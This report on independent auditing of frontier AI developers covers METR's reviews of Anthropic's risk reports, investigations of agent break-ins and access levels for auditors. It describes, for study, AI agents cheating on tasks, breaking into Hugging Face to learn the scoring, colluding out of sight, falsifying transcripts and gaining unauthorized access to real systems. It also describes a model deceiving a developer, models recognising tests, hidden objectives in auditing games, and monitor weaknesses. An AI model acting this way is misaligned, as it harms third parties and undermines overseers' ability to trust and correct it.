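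This time METR had two major objections. One concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic had relied on simulated scenarios, some of them designed to get a misaligned model to reveal its misalignment. If Opus 4.6 could recognize such a scenario as a test, its good behavior there would be weak evidence about its behavior elsewhere. Anthropic said it had reduced this problem by generating many scenarios anew for each run. METR expected that models could still recognize them as artificial, and wanted a proper analysis of how much this changed the results.

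METR also knew of misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, such as cheating on tasks. None of it was severe, but an assessment that misses mild misconduct may also miss more serious misconduct. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR recorded its view of this claim as "uncertain".

METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR did not trust to catch a dangerous ability as it emerged. METR wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model would fail. Such a prediction can turn out to be wrong, which makes it more informative than an employee's general impression.

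Anthropic settled some of METR's objections in private correspondence. It had scanned its training exercises for ones that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Staff had then checked whether the unscanned exercises looked worse than the rest. METR lowered that issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on covert sabotage, and said that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of it than the report had stated. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. That seems the right response, because Anthropic had still made an error, even though it made the company look worse than it should have.

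The correspondence made the review more accurate but harder for the public to check. METR marked the issues it had dropped or downgraded because of the correspondence, but readers can't always see the information that changed its mind. METR reviewed both the February 11 version of the report and the March 3 revision. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision, and promised another review if the text differed significantly.

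METR agreed with the overall conclusion but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence isn't available to an auditor working before a release, and it covers only the incidents that somebody has noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to a third party's real systems in January. This happened during testing, with some safeguards off, so METR's statement about public use was correct. But Anthropic had failed for seven months to notice a serious incident involving the model under review.

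### A survey of sixteen people

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic rated this risk very low and did not expect Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, to cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field.

Testing could no longer establish this because Opus 4.6 had *saturated* most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests couldn't show how much more it could do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic based its judgment primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

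METR wrote that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

Sixteen answers can establish little about the views of the whole staff. Even if all sixteen people had said the model could not replace a researcher, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17 percent of the staff could still have held the opposite view, at the 95 percent confidence level. A bigger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but if employees tend to misjudge the model in the same direction, even surveying all of them would not correct the error.

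Anthropic's summary also wrongly counted one person's blank answer as a negative one. Correcting the count from sixteen negative answers to fifteen raises the upper limit in the example above only from 17 to 18 percent. METR still classed the error as a significant issue, and there are good reasons to agree. Someone who leaves such a question blank may be unsure, and the survey was meant to detect doubt. A mistake in counting sixteen answers also gives outsiders reason to worry about the company's larger calculations that they cannot check.

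Anthropic had considered the danger of a model fully automating research, but METR's remaining objection was that AI could speed up AI research substantially well before then. A team that gets two years of work done in one has half as much time to prepare safeguards for what it builds, even if people still lead every project. Even a perfect survey showing that full automation was far away would therefore have left part of the risk unexamined.

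METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence Anthropic presented there. It agreed because of other evidence: its own measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete, early results from a programming benchmark called MirrorCode, and general impressions from Opus 4.6's time in public use. Nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field.

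METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found Anthropic's case for it inadequate. The second finding is more useful for judging future reports. If the sixteen employees surveyed would have given reassuring answers whether or not the model was dangerous, the fact that the survey was right about Opus 4.6 is no reason to trust the next survey, about a stronger model.

Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, and METR reviewed the planned changes too. METR also recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, and asked Anthropic to report other measures that would give earlier warning of progress.

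### A low risk and a threshold plausibly crossed

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted the next day. METR reviewed two sections of the report under very different conditions.

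Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment estimate with eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient. Among its limitations, the report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often and have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, two concerns METR had raised in March.

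On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) summed up the result in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

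A reviewer who sees only the company's report can judge whether its conclusion follows from the facts in it, but can do little to check those facts. The October agreement therefore gives readers less assurance than a review by the same organization with access to the data would. Jurkovic and colleagues stated this limit at the start of their review and expected different terms for future work.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. It saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data as part of a longer assessment inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI doubling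 the rate of progress.

The two judgments are compatible because a company deliberately sets an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level. A company can be late to recognize a crossing while its model is still below that level, but it loses some of the time the threshold was meant to give it.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly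 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic had some reason to say "not yet", since its estimate of 1.97 was below 2 and it thought the estimate was probably too high. But no available measurement was precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's companion assessment of Anthropic in October put the growth in benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Given figures like these, the threshold may or may not have been crossed, and Anthropic wrote roughly the same in the version that the public didn't see.

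Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a stronger conclusion from the evidence, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on most heavily in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

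METR published this review twelve weeks after Anthropic's report. Until then, readers had only the report's own statement, "not yet by a factor of 2". In its 2025 pilot review, METR instead commented on drafts, so Anthropic could correct many of the problems before anyone else read them. Reviewing drafts gives readers a better report, but reviewing after publication lets them see what the company wrote without help.

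### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by acting on computers) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study what the agents had done.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Many had received tasks that a mistake in the test made impossible, and had started looking for ways to cheat.

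In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scoring worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier reported, citing OpenAI, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. A company that believed the earlier account might lock away the answers and leave the actual incentive in place. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reported that researchers believed better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

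The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the two OpenAI had planned. After the first visit they questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back. In their second report they pointed out gaps, so OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts and invited them a third time. On the third visit they discovered that they had mistaken an agent's name, which appeared throughout the data, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the mistake might have gone into the published report.

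By the end, Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The three reviewers couldn't read all of this in the time they had, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". Their datasets were also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified passages, always on a small scale.

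OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it supplied computing credits that the investigators valued at about $400,000. It could redact nonpublic information, and it allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report. Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they worried their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the worry, but without it the report might have been harsher in tone or emphasis.

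The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. They studied the agents' conduct, not the decisions of OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company looked into why its safeguards had failed and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore got an independent account of the AI's conduct but had to rely on OpenAI and advisers it had chosen for an account of the company's mistakes.

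In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood tested how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR had not verified this, Bot Mutiny reported.

None of this was a full audit, because the Hugging Face investigators did not compare OpenAI's conduct with a criterion. They established facts that an auditor could use, but the auditor would still have to determine which promises in OpenAI's safety framework applied to a test of an unreleased model, and whether the company kept them.

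### Four incidents involving Claude

Anthropic had similar incidents. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems on three occasions, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff were assembling transcripts that METR had requested. Before METR had read any of them, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, including one that contained the January incident with Opus 4.6.

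All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

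Finding all four again is a reasonable but weak check on the search, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, and a reviewer from the same family may overlook the same things they do. An outside investigator could test the search by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

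By September 9 Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate. Anthropic's account of the incidents was already in dispute. Mowshowitz relates a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that claim. Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but someone has to read the transcripts closely to decide whether it also explains what Claude did there. A company has an obvious interest in the answer.

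Examiners who look at the same incident may disagree about its causes. Claude Mythos 5 deceived and pressured a real software developer during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). METR had raised the same problem about Opus 4.6 in March, and there was still no agreed solution.

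The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the causes of the most serious ones. Investigations would then depend less on invitations from companies. Outsiders now usually learn of an incident only after the company decides to disclose it. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did.

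### What outsiders can find in public documents

Outside reviewers can do some checks using only public documents. The Midas Project based its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on the model's system card and OpenAI's safety framework. In response, OpenAI called the framework ambiguous and read it narrowly, to mean that a "High" rating alone did not trigger the safeguards.

Public documents couldn't settle the dispute, but an auditor could have looked for evidence of how OpenAI's staff interpreted the framework before the release. A memo from that period adopting the narrower interpretation would have supported the company, while finding no mention of it before the complaint would have made OpenAI's reply much less convincing. The Midas Project had no special access and couldn't see such evidence, but it still got OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that an important safety promise was unclear.

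One reader of Anthropic's August report, ai.rud.is, highlighted an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and its discovery led the company to revise an earlier chemical and biological risk rating for the worse. None of METR's reviews up to then had covered this safeguard, because they concerned sabotage and automated research. The same reader noticed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before.

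Readers learned of the gap only because Anthropic chose to report it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found Anthropic's report as a whole moderately reassuring, assuming the company had not left out the worst. He had expected at least as many mistakes and was surprised that Anthropic disclosed all the ones it did. If readers punish a company for admitting mistakes, its next report may disclose fewer of them even if the company made just as many.

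Public evidence can also mislead. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. That argument is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included. Outsiders can use public documents to find contradictions between a company's statements, but checking those statements against the facts usually requires access to internal information.

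### The defects by kind

The table sorts the main defects into design, execution, evidence and reporting.

| Kind | Defect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Design | OpenAI's framework was unclear about when safeguards apply | The Midas Project compared public documents |
| Design | Anthropic's risk argument overlooked acceleration short of full automation | METR's May 2026 review |
| Execution | Cybersecurity tests had internet access by mistake | Anthropic searched its transcripts |
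| Execution | A classifier had an eleven-month gap | Anthropic disclosed it, as ai.rud.is noted |
| Evidence | A survey of 16 employees carried most of the argument | METR's May 2026 review |
| Evidence | The model may have recognized tests as tests | METR's March 2026 review |
| Evidence | A search for incidents missed a set of transcripts | Anthropic assembled records for METR |
| Reporting | A missing answer counted as a negative one | METR's May 2026 review |
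| Reporting | "Not yet by a factor of 2" hid how close the private estimate was | METR's November 2026 review, with private data |

None of the execution defects in the table came from METR's reviews of risk reports, probably because of the method more than the quality of Anthropic's work. METR mostly tested arguments, while execution defects show up in logs, settings and sign-off forms. The lack of such findings is therefore no evidence that Anthropic's staff follow their procedures.

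Five reviews of one developer by one organization also can't show how reliable the reviewer is. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time, which could mean that the risk really was low or that METR was inclined to agree. Its criticism in May and November is evidence against the second explanation. Still, nobody has seen METR review a report that wrongly claimed the risk was low, or knows how a company would respond if METR rejected its conclusion outright.

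In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties too close for real independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

Anthropic has repeatedly let METR examine its risk reports, so METR has had more chances to find fault with it than with its competitors. Developers that never invite a reviewer don't appear in the record. The reviews therefore don't show that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, but one pilot exercise on a single kind of risk is not enough to rank the four companies.

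More reviews would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. When METR and Anthropic both call a risk "low", they are giving expert judgments that may share the same blind spots. A second organization could review the same report, with the same access, before seeing METR's verdict. If the two disagreed, readers would learn how much the answer depends on which reviewer the company invited.

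## What auditors need to see

METR saw internal data for only one of its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report. That review deserves more confidence only to the extent that the data could have revealed problems and METR would have noticed them.

### Kinds of access

An auditor with *black-box access* can send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer does. *Gray-box access* adds some of the model's internals and records, such as its chain of thought or the probability it assigned to each possible next word. *White-box access* covers the whole model, including its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This lets the auditor study the activity inside the model as it answers and train a copy of it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about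 how the company built and uses the model.

Suppose Northmere reports that its filters stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests in test conversations. Someone who has only the report has to trust that figure. An auditor with black-box access could send the chatbot the same requests in Portuguese and find that it answers a third of them.

The chatbot refuses almost every dangerous request made in English. A black-box tester would see only these refusals, but an auditor with gray-box access can also read the chatbot's chain of thought. The auditor finds that before many of the refusals, the chatbot wrote that the request looked like a test. METR raised the same problem about Opus 4.6.

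Northmere also claims to have trained the model to forget how to grow a certain pathogen, and nothing in its answers or chain of thought suggests otherwise. An auditor with white-box access trains a copy of the model on a few examples, and the knowledge comes back. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which such light retraining almost completely undid a language model's safety measures. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model this way, though a customer using the chatbot couldn't.

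None of these methods would reveal a model that Northmere had never mentioned. To find one, the auditor needs access to the organization, especially its records of computing use. If Northmere owns 10,000 AI chips, it has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Its records show 6.1 million hours of known training runs and customer traffic, and 0.4 million hours of repairs and idle time. The missing 0.7 million hours would keep about 970 chips busy all month. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a gap may mean the company doesn't fully understand its own activities or is misleading the auditor. They also warn that this accounting is technically difficult, so in less thorough audits the auditor will probably have to take the company's word for how it used its chips.

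Other company records reveal more ordinary failures. Northmere's decision records show that the product director approved a release the day before the test results arrived. The incident log has no entries for four months, but two engineers remember the filters failing during that time. The auditor needs both the log and the engineers' accounts to discover this, because an empty log can mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody recorded the failures.

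An auditor can have a lot of one kind of access and very little of another. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied mostly on documents and on answers from staff. An outside tester with an ordinary customer account can use the model but has no access to documents.

### Does deeper access find more?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. The possible inputs to a model are practically unlimited, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and a long run of good answers can't prove that no bad answer exists. Black-box testers also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so they may not know which one failed.

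Casper and colleagues think that looking inside a model could provide better evidence that a problem is absent. They give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A tester could compare hundreds of its answers to conservative and liberal users and still miss the topic on which it panders. If an auditor found that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished the two groups, it would be much harder to believe that the model treated them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

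*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that such access avoids some of the risks of deeper access and works for any type of AI system. It also argues that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim now looks too strong, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

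These positions are compatible, because an auditor can start with black-box access and ask for more when a question requires it. Researchers have used *auditing games* to try to measure how much the additional access helps. In these games, one group gives a model a hidden flaw, and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of a game in which four teams investigated the same model. Its trainers had given it the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and had then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective, and that the team that failed was the one without access to the model's weights or training data.

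This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but one failure is weak evidence, since a single team can also fail through bad luck or lack of skill. The result also doesn't show whether the missing weights or the missing training data hurt the team more, so a company that wanted to share only one would learn little from it.

Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behavior.

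With only an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its investigations. Its success rate rose to 58.0 percent when it had a black-box tool that made the model continue fragments of plain text, written by a second AI, outside any conversation. With two similar black-box tools, the rates were 53.2 and 51.6 percent. Tools for reading or altering the model's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models, but did slightly worse than the chat window alone on the models with the more effective training against confessing.

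In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. AuditBench now gives it some support, though less than the averages suggest. The agent could not retrain the models or read their training data, so the experiment did not test two of the main uses of deep access. The best black-box tools also required more than a chat window, so an auditor with only a customer's account might not be able to use them.

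The benchmark also shows that auditing is hard with any tool. On the most difficult group of models, the agent succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time on average, and no tool beat the chat window by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real auditor would face a harder task, without ten guesses or the assurance that there is exactly one hidden behavior to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviors planted by brief retraining may be easier to detect than ones that develop during a model's normal training. However, Haiku 4.5 is far from the best investigator available at the end of 2026, and a stronger one might get more out of the same tools.

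Often the agent had the evidence but didn't use it well. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A tool for reading the model's internals pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was almost the right answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. In some investigations, the agent could have the model continue plain text without the second AI's help, but in two-thirds of them it never tried. A human auditor with a thousand pages of logs and a deadline could easily make similar mistakes.

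Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that a team of auditors judged only one of five models correctly in 160 person-hours, and two of five after getting another 80 hours and permission to train the models. An auditor who had full access and found nothing hidden should therefore say which methods were used and how often they work on known cases. Casper and colleagues similarly ask that every audit report disclose the auditor's access and methods so that readers can interpret the result.

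### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
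| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing and decision records; staff interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, weights included; training data; live monitoring; any decision or process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
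| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, the auditor looks for mistakes and assumes the company isn't actively lying. Northmere's auditor, who pulled release forms, questioned engineers and reran the biological test, worked at roughly level 2. If Northmere had hidden a second, stronger model from her, she would probably have missed it. At level 3 the auditor tries to rule out most such deception, and at level 4 nearly all of it. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea for level 4 from arms control, and think governments might one day need it to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

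They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that some other industries would not consider a level 1 engagement an audit. The label still helps, because a reader who sees "level 1" knows that the auditor accepted much of the company's account without verifying it.

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain, and the investigation of the Hugging Face breach suggests that they may be too low. The computing credits alone, excluding salaries, were worth about $400,000, which falls within the estimate for an entire level 1 audit. Auditors who use AI agents to read tens of thousands of files can cover far more material, but they have to pay for the agents.

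In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of that year. They suggested that level 3 could be achievable by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

### What developers have granted

METR came closest to testing the forecast for level 2. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also gave METR confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI from February 16 to March 16 instead of waiting for a model's release, so it did not make the mistake of examining only the products on sale.

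METR wanted to know whether a company could catch a misbehaving model by reading its chain of thought. This works much less well if the model can plan without writing anything down, and a customer can't rule that out by asking the model questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), confidential information about the models' architecture showed that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out.

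METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible. METR had good reason to ask, because such training could make the chain of thought look more informative than it is. At level 2, however, an auditor would want to see training records that support those statements.

METR went further at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company with access to internal systems. The researcher tested the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found weaknesses in it. An Anthropic employee had proposed this exercise separately, and the report included no equivalent at the other three companies. METR wrote that it hoped to do the same at those companies.

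The companies could not block the report, but they could decide which of their confidential information went into it. A company could also leave without METR telling anyone, provided it had not yet approved any such information for the report. METR named the four companies that stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and dropped out. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

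The *Frontier Risk Report* examined how whole companies use AI, which goes beyond level 1 of Brundage and colleagues' standards. It probably didn't reach level 2, where auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and check that the company ran its tests as described.

In October, Anthropic offered a METR team considerably more, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who get company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with them as they would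 with colleagues working on the same risks. It gave up any veto over what METR publishes, but can demand redactions in a few categories.

The main benefit of inside access is that the team no longer has to know what to ask for. An outsider who requests documents one at a time can't request a memo that nobody has mentioned, but someone with a company laptop can find it in a search or hear about it at lunch. Northmere's auditor learned only by chance, in an interview, that the product director had signed alone at two earlier releases.

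However, having the same access as the risk team doesn't give METR's researchers anything that Anthropic keeps from that team. If executives made a decision and told only the people who needed to know, the researchers might know no more about it than most employees. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the legal position, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

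Besides METR, Anthropic named as evaluators SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators could cover subjects that METR's reviews have left out, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The AuditBench results support that view, because the agent in those experiments repeatedly failed to use what it had access to.

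By early December the arrangement was about seven weeks old. If it lasts, it should give METR most of the access that level 2 requires, at one company and mainly for the risks that METR studies. METR's November review, which used extensive internal data, may already come close to level 2 for the section it covered. If so, level 2 would be a few months behind the January forecast. None of the reviews described so far reaches level 3, which requires white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any decision. Anthropic also noted that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge with a level 1 audit.

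### Secrets, security and staff time

Developers have several reasons to limit access. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a test exactly if it depends on proprietary techniques, or on technical infrastructure the company can't share securely. Brundage and colleagues also mention legal obstacles, such as privacy law, which restricts access to some training data, and export controls, which may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

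Developers also worry that an auditor who works for several of them could carry one company's ideas to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors. That is a good answer to the worry about what auditors remember, but it doesn't address the risk that someone could steal files from an auditor's computers.

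METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used it to run up a large bill on public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. These incidents give developers a fair reason to hesitate before sending an evaluator their weights, but a weaker reason to refuse an evaluator access to the weights on the developer's own systems.

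Working on site is the simplest way to give auditors access while keeping the developer's information confidential. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities in person. An AI auditor could likewise use the developer's computers in the developer's building, under a confidentiality agreement, and leave with only notes and conclusions.

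Companies considering a merger use *clean rooms*, isolated physical or digital spaces where a few people can study the other side's secrets. Those people form a *clean team*, which takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could similarly let only two named employees see a developer's training methods, and keep both away from work for that developer's competitors.

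Auditors can also work remotely, without holding a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a connection that lets an auditor run almost any analysis while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In another version, the auditor gets full access to a mock model, writes tests for it and sends them to the developer to run on the real one. These systems are difficult to design because some harmless-looking measurements could let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for resolving disputes over individual requests, so that a developer can object to one measurement without refusing the whole audit.

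A *secure enclave* is a sealed environment in which the test and the model can run together without the auditor copying the model or the developer seeing the test. According to Brundage and colleagues, the privacy software group OpenMined has tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Enclaves may eventually work for the largest models, but auditors can't rely on them today.

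Some of these safeguards make the audit worse. If auditors work on laptops that the company issues and monitors, the company can protect its files but also see which ones the auditors open and which employees they contact. A nervous engineer may then avoid messaging the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests, partly so that it can't train its models to pass them. An auditor working on site therefore needs at least some tests, notes and conversations that the company can't monitor.

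Splitting the work among several auditors limits how much any one of them could leak, but it has a similar drawback. An auditor who sees only the chatbot and another who sees only the computing accounts may each find nothing wrong, when together they would have noticed that Northmere's inventory was missing a model. Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who combines the findings, so at least one outsider has to see a great deal.

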